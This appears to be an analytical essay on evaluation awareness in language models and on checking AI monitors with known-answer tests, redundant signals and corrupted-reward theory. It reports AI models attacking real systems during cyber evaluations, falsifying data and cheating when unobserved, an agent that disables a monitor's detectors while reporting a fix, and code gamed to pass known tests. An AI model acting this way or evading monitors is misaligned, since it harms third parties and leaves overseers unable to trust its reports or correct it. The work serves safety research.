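*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early systematic study by Needham and colleagues (2025) of how models distinguish evaluation from deployment. A later paper, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. At each model's best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. So the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but the classifier's success doesn't show that the models use it.

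Larger models seem to be better at detecting evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a consistent mathematical relationship between model size and this ability, across models that included the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Developers' reports now contain figures for frontier models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness, but as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out, they use different metrics. The latest figures from OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate the problem:

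| Model and setting | What counted as awareness | Share of runs | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, tests for deception, very high reasoning effort | The written reasoning mentions being tested | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests, maximum effort | Same | 50.6% | None given |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | Same | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, automated behavioural audit | Readouts of internal activity connect awareness to a choice the model makes | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%, Mythos 5.1: 35%, Opus 5: 32% |

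Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, produced the first two rows, which OpenAI published. In one of its tests, a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Despite this difference, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days. That conclusion is reasonable given the arithmetic above.

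The Mythos 5.2 figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic's report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. This gap is serious because an overseer needs the direction to correct the results. A 43% rate could mean that the model hides bad conduct in nearly half of the audits, or that it treats a fictional scenario more casually than it would a real one, and the two cases call for opposite corrections.

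A high rate of suspicion can also be harmless, because the difference in suspicion between the test and real use is what matters. The UK AISI case study notes that the task itself may make a model suspect a test. If people give the model the same tasks in deployment, it will be suspicious there too, and the test is still a fair sample of its conduct.

### Changing what the model believes

Experimenters can test whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour by altering what the model believes about a task while keeping the task the same. In one such experiment, peralice added a line to the start of a honeypot task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since the work took a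 couple of days and used a single environment, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be revealing. If the result holds up, a recognisable test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five, but a similar test of Fable 5.1 would have been nearly accurate.

The wording of a line that tells a model whether it is being evaluated matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to output a particular marker when it believes it is being tested. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker more common, and telling it that it wasn't made the marker almost disappear. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. An experimenter who had tried only the deployment wording might have concluded that the model's beliefs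 about being tested hardly mattered.

Researchers can also change a model's belief about whether it is being tested by steering, or adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity as it runs. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that suppressing patterns linked to test awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception or power-seeking. Even with this steering, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering. So test awareness made Mythos Preview's misuse results look better, but didn't account for all of its advantage over the earlier models.

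The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered the model's awareness of being tested up and down, with 500 runs per prompt at each setting, and separated runs by whether the model thought the user was testing its abilities or its limits. The model was more likely to comply with the request when it thought its abilities were being tested. A single figure for awareness combines the two beliefs, which could push behaviour in different directions.

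*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models may behave this way because they try to give researchers what they seem to want, rather than because they are scheming. In its experiments, steering the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with patterns related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with patterns related to scheming. The cause affects how a developer should fix the model, but the test result still can't be trusted, because a model that behaves well to please an examiner may behave differently when no examiner is there.

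### Tests that were real

A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents, involving seven test runs and four Claude models, in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

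In July 2026, Anthropic published the first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The company then thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. Its longer analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, withdrew that explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

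One reason was that Claude Mythos 5 read the same evidence differently out of context. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated them that way about 1% of the time.

Anthropic also returned to decision points in the transcripts, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue:

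| Model | What Anthropic added | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Realistic signs that the system was real | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of cases instead of 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | The model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated alternative |
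| Opus 4.7 | A business record showing that the company was real | Almost nothing: it acted against the target in 67% of cases instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of cases, mostly only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It stopped in every case |

Signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that it might be, but the model acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Only a plain statement that the host was real stopped it from continuing by the original route, so its written doubts did not reliably predict when it would stop. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and information about permission changed its behaviour. This difference suggests that the two models need different remedies, and an evaluation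 that recorded only whether each model attacked would have missed it.

These runs show that the models took harmful actions against real systems, since none of the targets were simulated. They are poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the task was to carry out a cyberattack and Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing incidents by transcripts would not give a meaningful rate, though, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and far fewer can have also involved an attack exercise that was going badly.

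Anthropic then tried to measure the behaviour in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had said it believed something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The simulation therefore can't distinguish a model that does harm only in simulations from one that would also harm a real system after convincing itself that the system was simulated. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised all the rates. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any single rate.

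UK AISI faced the same difficulty with Astra. In its simulated exercises, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. The institute says it is unclear how much this influenced the attacks. It adds that the attacks would be notably weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a real environment if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake.

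This weakens the earlier conclusion that failures remain informative. Suppose a model that is safe in real use treats an obvious simulation as a game and fails 10% of the time instead of 1%. The unsafe model fails 18% of the time, so it is then only 1.8 times as likely to fail as the safe one.

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. After the incidents, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It has since added such exercises to its tests, which should catch similar misconduct, but it expects other gaps remain.

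### Ways of checking a test result

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, so that models have fewer clues that they are being tested. The incidents support this, since a more convincing exercise would at least have shown how Mythos 5 behaves when the evidence is ambiguous. However, realism gets harder to achieve as models improve, and some of the clues come from the testers' own tools. For example, a language model writes the human messages in Anthropic's simulations, and Anthropic notes that they can read as machine-written.

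Even removing every sign of a test wouldn't catch the covertly misaligned model that Brazilek and Ornament describe, which behaves as if it were being tested unless it is sure that it is in deployment. They propose making deployment look more like a test, so that the model is never sure. The cybersecurity incidents suggest this could be dangerous, since some models seem to take more risks when they can reason that the situation isn't real.

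*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing information about specific evaluations and oversight methods from models' training data. That might make a particular test harder to recognise, but a model could still notice that a scenario is implausible. Cam acknowledges that the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

A second approach compares a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in use. A large difference means that the test predicts badly. UK AISI also collects records of real deployment, but uses them to measure how well models can tell deployment from evaluation, not whether they behave differently. A developer can start comparing behavior before public release by monitoring how the model acts when its own staff use it. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of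 completions the model worked around safety controls or launched other agents with permission checks disabled.

The objection to comparing evaluation results with a model's behavior in deployment is that this behavior is known only through monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. A model's mistaken or convenient belief can therefore corrupt the monitoring results from deployment as well as the evaluation result. Serious misconduct may also be so rare that the comparison reveals it only after it has done damage.

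The third option is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's.

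To check the realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Sol is the weaker model, and Astra might notice flaws that Sol misses. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models had produced those conversations, so part of the gap may come from Astra rather than from the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The tasks where a model mentioned a test therefore don't explain the improvement, but it could still be explained by Astra recognizing tests without mentioning them.

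Tests drawn from past work also cover only what people have already asked for. OpenAI warns that its internal tasks differ from its customers'. The simulation replaces only the last turn, whereas the cybersecurity incidents developed over 10 hours or more. The monitor judged none of either model's endings to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor misses nothing and Astra never noticed the simulation, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000.

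## Testing the monitors with known answers

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, just like a working monitor when there is nothing to detect. A fault that stays hidden until someone needs the broken part, such as a flat battery in a smoke detector, is called a latent fault.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated exercise. An engineer asks a coding agent to repair a service that keeps running out of memory. The service scans AI models' outputs for signs of deception and self-preservation. The agent edits the functions that load the search patterns so that they return empty lists, then reports that the service is fixed. The service should no longer crash, but it can no longer detect those signs. The researchers had trained this model to sabotage its developer's work, though a careless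 repair could have the same result.

The fewer false alarms a monitor raises, the harder it is for an overseer to tell from its silence that it has stopped working. If a working monitor raises one false alarm a day on average, at random times, the chance of a silent week is about 1 in 1,000, so a silent week is a good reason to check the monitor. If it raises one a month, about 80% of weeks will be silent even if it is working.

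### A monitor that was not running

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already had monitors reading the chain-of-thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Nobody had connected them to those runs, and a person waiting for alerts cannot tell a monitor that was never connected from one that has broken down.

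OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Davies and Bearman soften this to "likely", with good reason. By then OpenAI had used hindsight to improve how well its monitor caught the kinds of behaviour involved, so the incident was no longer a fair test. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim either. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI, but the agreed scope of its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not include the effectiveness of safeguards.

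Paging the security team might not have stopped the agents. On 27 June, responders had traced an alert from another security tool to the same kind of evaluation, and OpenAI reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop the run. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep also doubts that alarms based on written reasoning are precise enough to use across millions of runs. OpenAI's post gives no false-alarm rate that would settle the point.

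OpenAI now requires these monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Comparing the number of runs started with the number the monitor scored can show whether staff follow such a rule, because the two should match. This comparison would have revealed the gap in July, but it would miss a monitoring service with empty detectors, because that service still receives every run and returns a result for each.

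### Passive and active diagnosis

Comparing counts is a form of passive diagnosis, in which the overseer uses only the signals that the system already produces. In active diagnosis, the overseer adds an input with a known effect, which engineers call an auxiliary signal, and checks whether the effect appears in the monitoring signal. For example, an operator who suspects that a pressure gauge is stuck can open a valve slightly and see whether the needle moves.

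Active diagnosis can expose some false signals that passive checks cannot. In *Secure control against replay attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) consider an intruder who records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation, then replays them to the control system while disrupting the plant. They compare this to replaying security camera footage. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues note in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that the malware Stuxnet hid its attack on uranium centrifuges in Iran partly by this method. Because the recorded readings came from a plant that was working normally, they agree with each other and with the model of the plant. Under some common control schemes, a passive detector eventually becomes no more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than during normal operation.

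The remedy is to add a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to the commands that control the plant:

$$u_k = u_k^* + \Delta u_k$$

Here $u_k^*$ is the command the controller would normally send at step $k$, and $\Delta u_k$ is the watermark, which the intruder must not be able to see. Unlike a live sensor, a recording shows the plant responding to an old watermark rather than the current one.

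Suppose that once a minute a computer randomly makes a pump run slightly faster or slower, and the water level in a tank clearly responds each time. Over 20 minutes, live readings reflect all 20 changes. A recording of earlier readings has a 50% chance of matching each change, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20. Real readings are noisy, so one detector that Weerakkody and colleagues describe simulates the plant's response to these random changes, called the watermark, and measures how strongly the readings correlate with the simulated response. The correlation is positive for live readings and absent for a recording.

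The random changes also make the plant run less well. In Weerakkody and colleagues' simulation of four water tanks, a watermark exposed a replay attack but raised the control cost by 30%. A watermark also doesn't expose an intruder who adds an error to live readings. A gauge that shows the true water level plus half a metre still rises and falls with the pump.

### Planting known answers

An overseer can use a random number to test a log in the same way. The overseer generates a new number, has a command print it during the run, and checks that it appears in the log. A log copied from an earlier run won't contain it.

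In the repair case, the overseer could add a test that is certain to fail, waiting until the agent has finished so that the agent doesn't try to fix it. The log and the exit code from a new run should then both show a failure. If they show every test passing, something between the test and the overseer is losing failures. The test's location matters because, if the program that runs the tests skips one file, a failure planted in any other file will show up normally and the overseer won't notice the skipped file.

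These are known-answer tests, cases with a result that the overseer already knows. For a monitor that reads records, the case can be a transcript with planted misconduct, or a log with a planted error like the ones that Dai and colleagues gave to models and people. Such a test can reveal faults that other checks miss:

| State of the monitor | Alerts in normal use | Runs started and runs scored | Planted misconduct |
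| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working, with nothing to report | None | Equal | Alert arrives |
| Not connected to these runs | None | Unequal | No alert |
| Running with empty detectors | None | Equal | No alert |
| Detecting, but sending alerts to an address nobody reads | None | Equal | No alert |

To catch all three faults, a test has to cover the whole route from the agent's action to the response to the alert. If the overseer gives a planted transcript directly to the monitor, the result shows only whether the monitor can detect the misconduct in it. A harmless imitation of misconduct in a live run also tests whether the harness logs the action, whether the log reaches the monitor and whether somebody responds to the alert. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its security controls work, along with decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them.

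How often an overseer should test a monitor depends on how long an undetected fault can safely last. Suppose a monitor breaks about once a year without anyone noticing. If the overseer tests it monthly, each fault lasts about two weeks on average, and the monitor is broken about 4% of the time. Daily tests reduce this to about 0.1%.

Known-answer tests also carry risks. Staff who receive many planted alerts may start to treat real ones as drills, and planted records can mislead anyone who later relies on the log. The overseer should therefore list the planted cases in advance and give a hash of the list to an outside party, so that nobody can later dismiss a real alert as a planted one. The cases also have to look ordinary, because a monitor that is a language model may detect a test.

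### How many tests are enough

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of a monitor's performance to decide how much monitoring, and what kind, an agent needs. One test can show that a monitor is working, but measuring how often it misses something takes many more. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of faults like the planted ones, its chance of catching all of $n$ independent cases is

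$$(1-m)^n$$

With a miss rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. An overseer who sees no misses in 300 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss or a smaller set of tests weakens the conclusion:

| Tests | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
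| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Someone could produce 300 cases by taking ten examples of misconduct and changing the names and wording. If the monitor catches either all the versions of an example or none of them, those 300 cases count as only ten, and the limit is 26%. The result also applies only to the monitor that was tested, so a new model or prompt requires new tests. The overseer also needs clean cases, because a monitor that flags everything would never miss misconduct.

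### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can also plant the flaw in the agent. Treutlein and colleagues did this to test Anthropic's pre-release model audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade the audit. They mixed these with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results.

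The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each benign model less than 50%. The automated agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its assessments of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. The auditor recovered the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. The test therefore also showed that the failure was in combining the assessments, and a developer could probably fix that step without changing the rest of the audit.

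Part of the difficulty was that the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. All three saboteurs' average scores would have stood out against those of the released version of Sonnet 4.5. However, three successes out of three is little evidence about the miss rate, which could be as high as 63% by the calculation above.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test without human auditors. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

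The agent included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had the model continue a varied set of raw texts outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned. Allowing ten guesses makes these rates generous. Every model also had a planted flaw, so the study can't show how often the agent would accuse a sound one. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. (An earlier auditing agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, but on different models.)

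One of the 14 behaviours resembles the weakened test in the repair case. Given an impossible programming problem, the model wrote code that produced the expected answers for the known tests and presented it as a complete solution. As in Anthropic's audit, the system had relevant evidence but failed to use it. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

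### Real faults and planted ones

Real faults may not resemble planted ones. *AuditBench* gives good reason to worry about this, because the detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, and in 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that natural flaws may be even harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant behaviours tends to leave recognisable traces inside a model.

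The objection matters much less for latent faults. A crude test is enough to expose a monitor with empty detectors, because such a monitor misses crude errors as well as subtle ones. A monitor that misses obvious planted misconduct is also unlikely to do better when an agent is trying to hide something. Failing a known-answer test is therefore stronger evidence about real performance than passing one.

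Using varied test cases addresses another part of the objection. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways, because tools that helped with their easier models often made results worse on the harder ones. An overseer can also test a monitor on records of real incidents, as long as nobody has already used those records to improve it. OpenAI could no longer use the Hugging Face incident this way, but it could set aside records of the next incident.

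No test can cover faults that nobody knows how to plant. Treutlein and colleagues give two candidates: work that is slightly worse than it should be but looks like an honest mistake, and sabotage by a model that acts only when it is certain it isn't in an audit. Suppose a share $q$ of real faults resemble the planted ones, and the monitor misses a share $m$ of those and an unknown share $u$ of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

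$$qm + (1-q)u$$

If $q$ is 80% and 300 tests have shown that $m$ is below 1%, the overall rate could still be almost 21%, because $u$ could be 100%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower that figure by less than one percentage point. If testers learned to plant half of the missing kinds and showed that the monitor catches them equally well, the figure would fall to about 11%.

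## Working out which signal is false

An overseer can use known-answer tests to learn how well a monitor works before anyone relies on it, but the tests don't show which signal to believe when two disagree about a real run. Suppose that in the repair case the log gives the test's exit code as 0, meaning success, while the outside server recorded a 1. The overseer has detected a fault, because at least one record must be wrong, but the two records would look the same whichever one was false. Finding out which signal is false, called isolation, takes more evidence than detection, and control theorists have worked out how much more.

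### Fault signatures

Engineers isolate faults by comparing signals in several combinations. Each fault makes some residuals non-zero and leaves others at zero, and this pattern is the fault's signature. If the agent's report, the log and the server each give the number of failed tests, the overseer can compare them in pairs:

| False signal | Report minus log | Log minus server | Report minus server |
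| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Non-zero | Zero | Non-zero |
| Log | Non-zero | Non-zero | Zero |
| Server | Zero | Non-zero | Non-zero |

If only one signal can be false, the overseer can identify it by looking up the pattern of non-zero residuals. But with just two signals there is only one residual, and a fault in either signal makes it non-zero, so both faults produce the same pattern.

Signatures are also not unique if two signals can be false. If the report and the log are wrong by the same amount, the residuals match the signature of a false server reading, which is why readings of 0, 0, 4 were ambiguous. If the two false signals show different wrong numbers, all three residuals are non-zero, so the overseer knows that at least two signals are false, but any of the three could be the correct one.

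Extra relations help only if they involve different signals. The numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests should add up to the total in the repository, but an error in any of these four numbers breaks the sum in the same way. Suppose the overseer also compares the number of failing tests with the server's count of failing tests. An error in the first number now breaks both relations, and an error in the server's count breaks only the comparison. An error in one of the other three numbers breaks only the sum, so the overseer still can't tell which of those three is wrong.

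A residual of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because a signal can be false in one respect and accurate in another. For example, a log can omit a file edit but still give the right exit code. It then disagrees with the list of changed files but agrees with the server. A false list would produce the same pattern, so an overseer who expects a false log to disagree with every signal it is compared with would wrongly blame the list.

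### How many signals isolation needs

The conclusions we can draw from a signature depend on which signals can be false at once. A fault hypothesis is an explicit list of the sets of signals that may be false together, and the simplest kind only sets a maximum number, $s$, of false signals. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) builds this limit into the problem. A sound sensor's reading has to match the state of the system, apart from some noise, while a false sensor can show anything. A solution is a state and a set of at most $s$ false sensors that together account for every reading.

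Secure state estimation is the study of how to recover a system's state when an attacker controls some of its sensors. Without noise, detecting up to $s$ false sensors requires that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $s$ are removed. Recovering the true state requires that they still determine it after any $2s$ are removed. If each sensor gives a direct copy of the state, one remaining sensor is enough, so detection takes $s+1$ sensors and recovery takes $2s+1$.

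The detection result has a short proof. Suppose at most $s$ sensors are false, but all the readings fit a single state. The sound sensors' readings determine the true state on their own, and they fit that single state, so it must be the true state. The supposedly false readings therefore fit the true state too, which means they weren't false.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove the recovery result by comparing two possible worlds. In the notation of the parity method, a state $x$ with errors $f$ gives the readings $Cx + f$. Suppose a second state $x'$ with errors $f'$ would give the same readings, and that at most $s$ sensors are false in each world. Then

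$$Cx + f = Cx' + f' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(x - x') = f' - f$$

The right-hand side is zero except at the sensors that are false in one world or the other, and there are at most $2s$ of those. The remaining sensors would give the same readings for $x$ and $x'$. So if the sensors left after removing any $2s$ always determine the state, there is no second world.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that removing some set of $2s$ sensors would leave $x$ and $x'$ indistinguishable. Let half of that set show what they would show in state $x$, and the other half what they would show in state $x'$. If the true state is $x$, the $s$ sensors in the second half are false, and if it is $x'$, the $s$ sensors in the first half are false. The readings are the same in both cases, so no method can tell which state is the true one.

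For copies of one number, such as the count of failed tests, the requirements are:

| Signals that can be false | Copies needed to detect this | Copies needed to recover the truth | Readings that are ambiguous with one copy fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0, 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0, 0, 4, 4 |

If at most one of three copies can be false, readings of 0, 4 and 4 mean that the answer is 4, because an answer of 0 would require two false copies. If at most two of five copies can be false, readings of 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4 also mean that the answer is 4, because 0 would require three false copies.

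These are worst-case numbers. If four copies read 0, 2, 4 and 4, and up to two may be false, the true value must still be 4, because any other value would require at least three false copies. The overseer needs all $2s+1$ copies only when the false ones agree with each other, which someone falsifying them would try to arrange. The numbers also assume that every observer sees the same readings. If a false signal can give different observers different readings, the number required for the observers to agree can rise to $3s+1$.

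### Signals that are not copies

More signals are necessary when each one shows only part of the state. If any $n$ of them are enough to determine the state, detecting that up to $s$ are false takes $n+s$ signals, and recovering the state takes $n+2s$. Beard's four gyroscopes measure rotation about three axes, and any three of them are enough to determine it. One set of readings can reveal that a gyroscope has failed, but not which one. Identifying the failed gyroscope from one set of readings takes a fifth, tilted so that any three of the five are still enough.

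*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with five sensors, any two of which determine the state. If two sensors can be false, recovering the state takes six. With five, one sensor may fit two different states while two fit only the first and two fit only the second, which leaves the overseer with two equally good explanations. Five sensors would be enough if they all measured the same quantity, because the three true readings would outnumber the two false ones.

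Shoukry and Tabuada also point out that recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors can be false. This is a serious problem for a majority vote among the six signals in the repair case. If the four that depend on the agent or its harness are wrong together, they outvote the exit code and the rerun.

A more careful fault hypothesis lists which sets of signals can be false together, instead of only limiting how many can be false. The two-worlds proof still works, but now the signals that remain after removing any two of the listed sets must determine the answer. For example, suppose the overseer assumes that only one of three sets can be wrong at a time: the four signals that depend on the agent or its harness, the exit code, or the rerun. Removing any two sets leaves one, so the overseer can recover the answer by giving each set one vote. This stops working if the exit code and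 the rerun can be wrong for the same reason, because the hypothesis assumes that they are never wrong together.

Even uncorrupted sensors normally differ a little because of noise. Mishra and colleagues look for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent, over a long period, with an estimate based on that group alone. An attacker can still make changes small enough to pass as noise, but under the paper's assumptions, given enough readings, these changes will very probably add almost nothing to the error in the estimate. One assumption is that the same sensors stay false throughout. This may not hold for AI agents, since the log might be incomplete for one run and the report wrong about the next.

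Searching for the false signals can also take a long time. With 6 signals, of which up to 2 may be false, there are 22 possible sets of false signals to check, including the case where none are false. With 20 signals and up to 5 false, there are 21,700. Shoukry and colleagues built a solver that avoids checking most of these sets one by one. An overseer with only a handful of signals can try every set.

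### Learning from a reward that may be false

A program that learns from feedback has the same problem as an overseer. In reinforcement learning, this feedback is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

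In their model, the agent moves between states, such as being in the shower or in the kitchen. State $i$ has a true reward $\dot R(i)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

$$\hat R(i) = C_i\big(\dot R(i)\big)$$

where the corruption function $C_i$ describes what that state does to the reward signal. In a sound state it changes nothing. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1. The agent's regret is the amount of true reward it misses out on, compared with an agent that knew the true rewards and the corruption from the start.

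Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can learn reliably. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same.

Suppose the robot can take showers or bake cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for both. In one possible world, the true reward is 1 for baking and 0 for showering, and in another these values are swapped. A robot that spends 70% of its time baking averages 0.7 per step in the first world and 0.3 in the second, where it could have earned 1 by always showering. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so in at least one of them it earns at least 0.5 per step less than it could have.

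The premise is extreme. Nothing in it connects the observed reward to the true one, so Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. More usefully, they show that limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. In some environments that are otherwise easy and have at most two corrupt states, an agent can still do almost as badly as possible, whether it maximises the observed reward or treats it only as evidence about the true one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case loss approaches 0.99 per step.

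The agents fail because they can observe a state's reward only from within that state, so they have a single reading of each reward and nothing to compare it with. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, for example from a supervisor's description. Corruption then depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the information.

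Their example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt:

| Feedback | Rewards of states 1 and 2, seen from state 1 | Rewards of states 1 and 2, seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0, unknown | unknown, 1 | 0, 0 or 0, 1 or 1, 1 |
| Decoupled | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the reward pair (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of rewards. Any other pair would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards.

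Two observers are enough here because they agree. If state 2 had shown 0, 0, the agent could not have known whether the second reward was 0 or 1. To guarantee an answer when up to $q$ states are corrupt, the agent must be able to observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, as in the $2s+1$ rule for copies.

An overseer could use the same idea when an agent's workspace might distort the results of tests run inside it. The overseer could run the agent's code in three other workspaces that the agent has never touched, and accept the majority result if at most one of them can be faulty. This works for errors caused by a particular location, such as a broken sensor or a badly configured machine, but not for errors the evaluator makes everywhere. For example, a supervisor with a mistaken idea of good work will give the same wrong rating from every state.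 Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing such biases under different assumptions.

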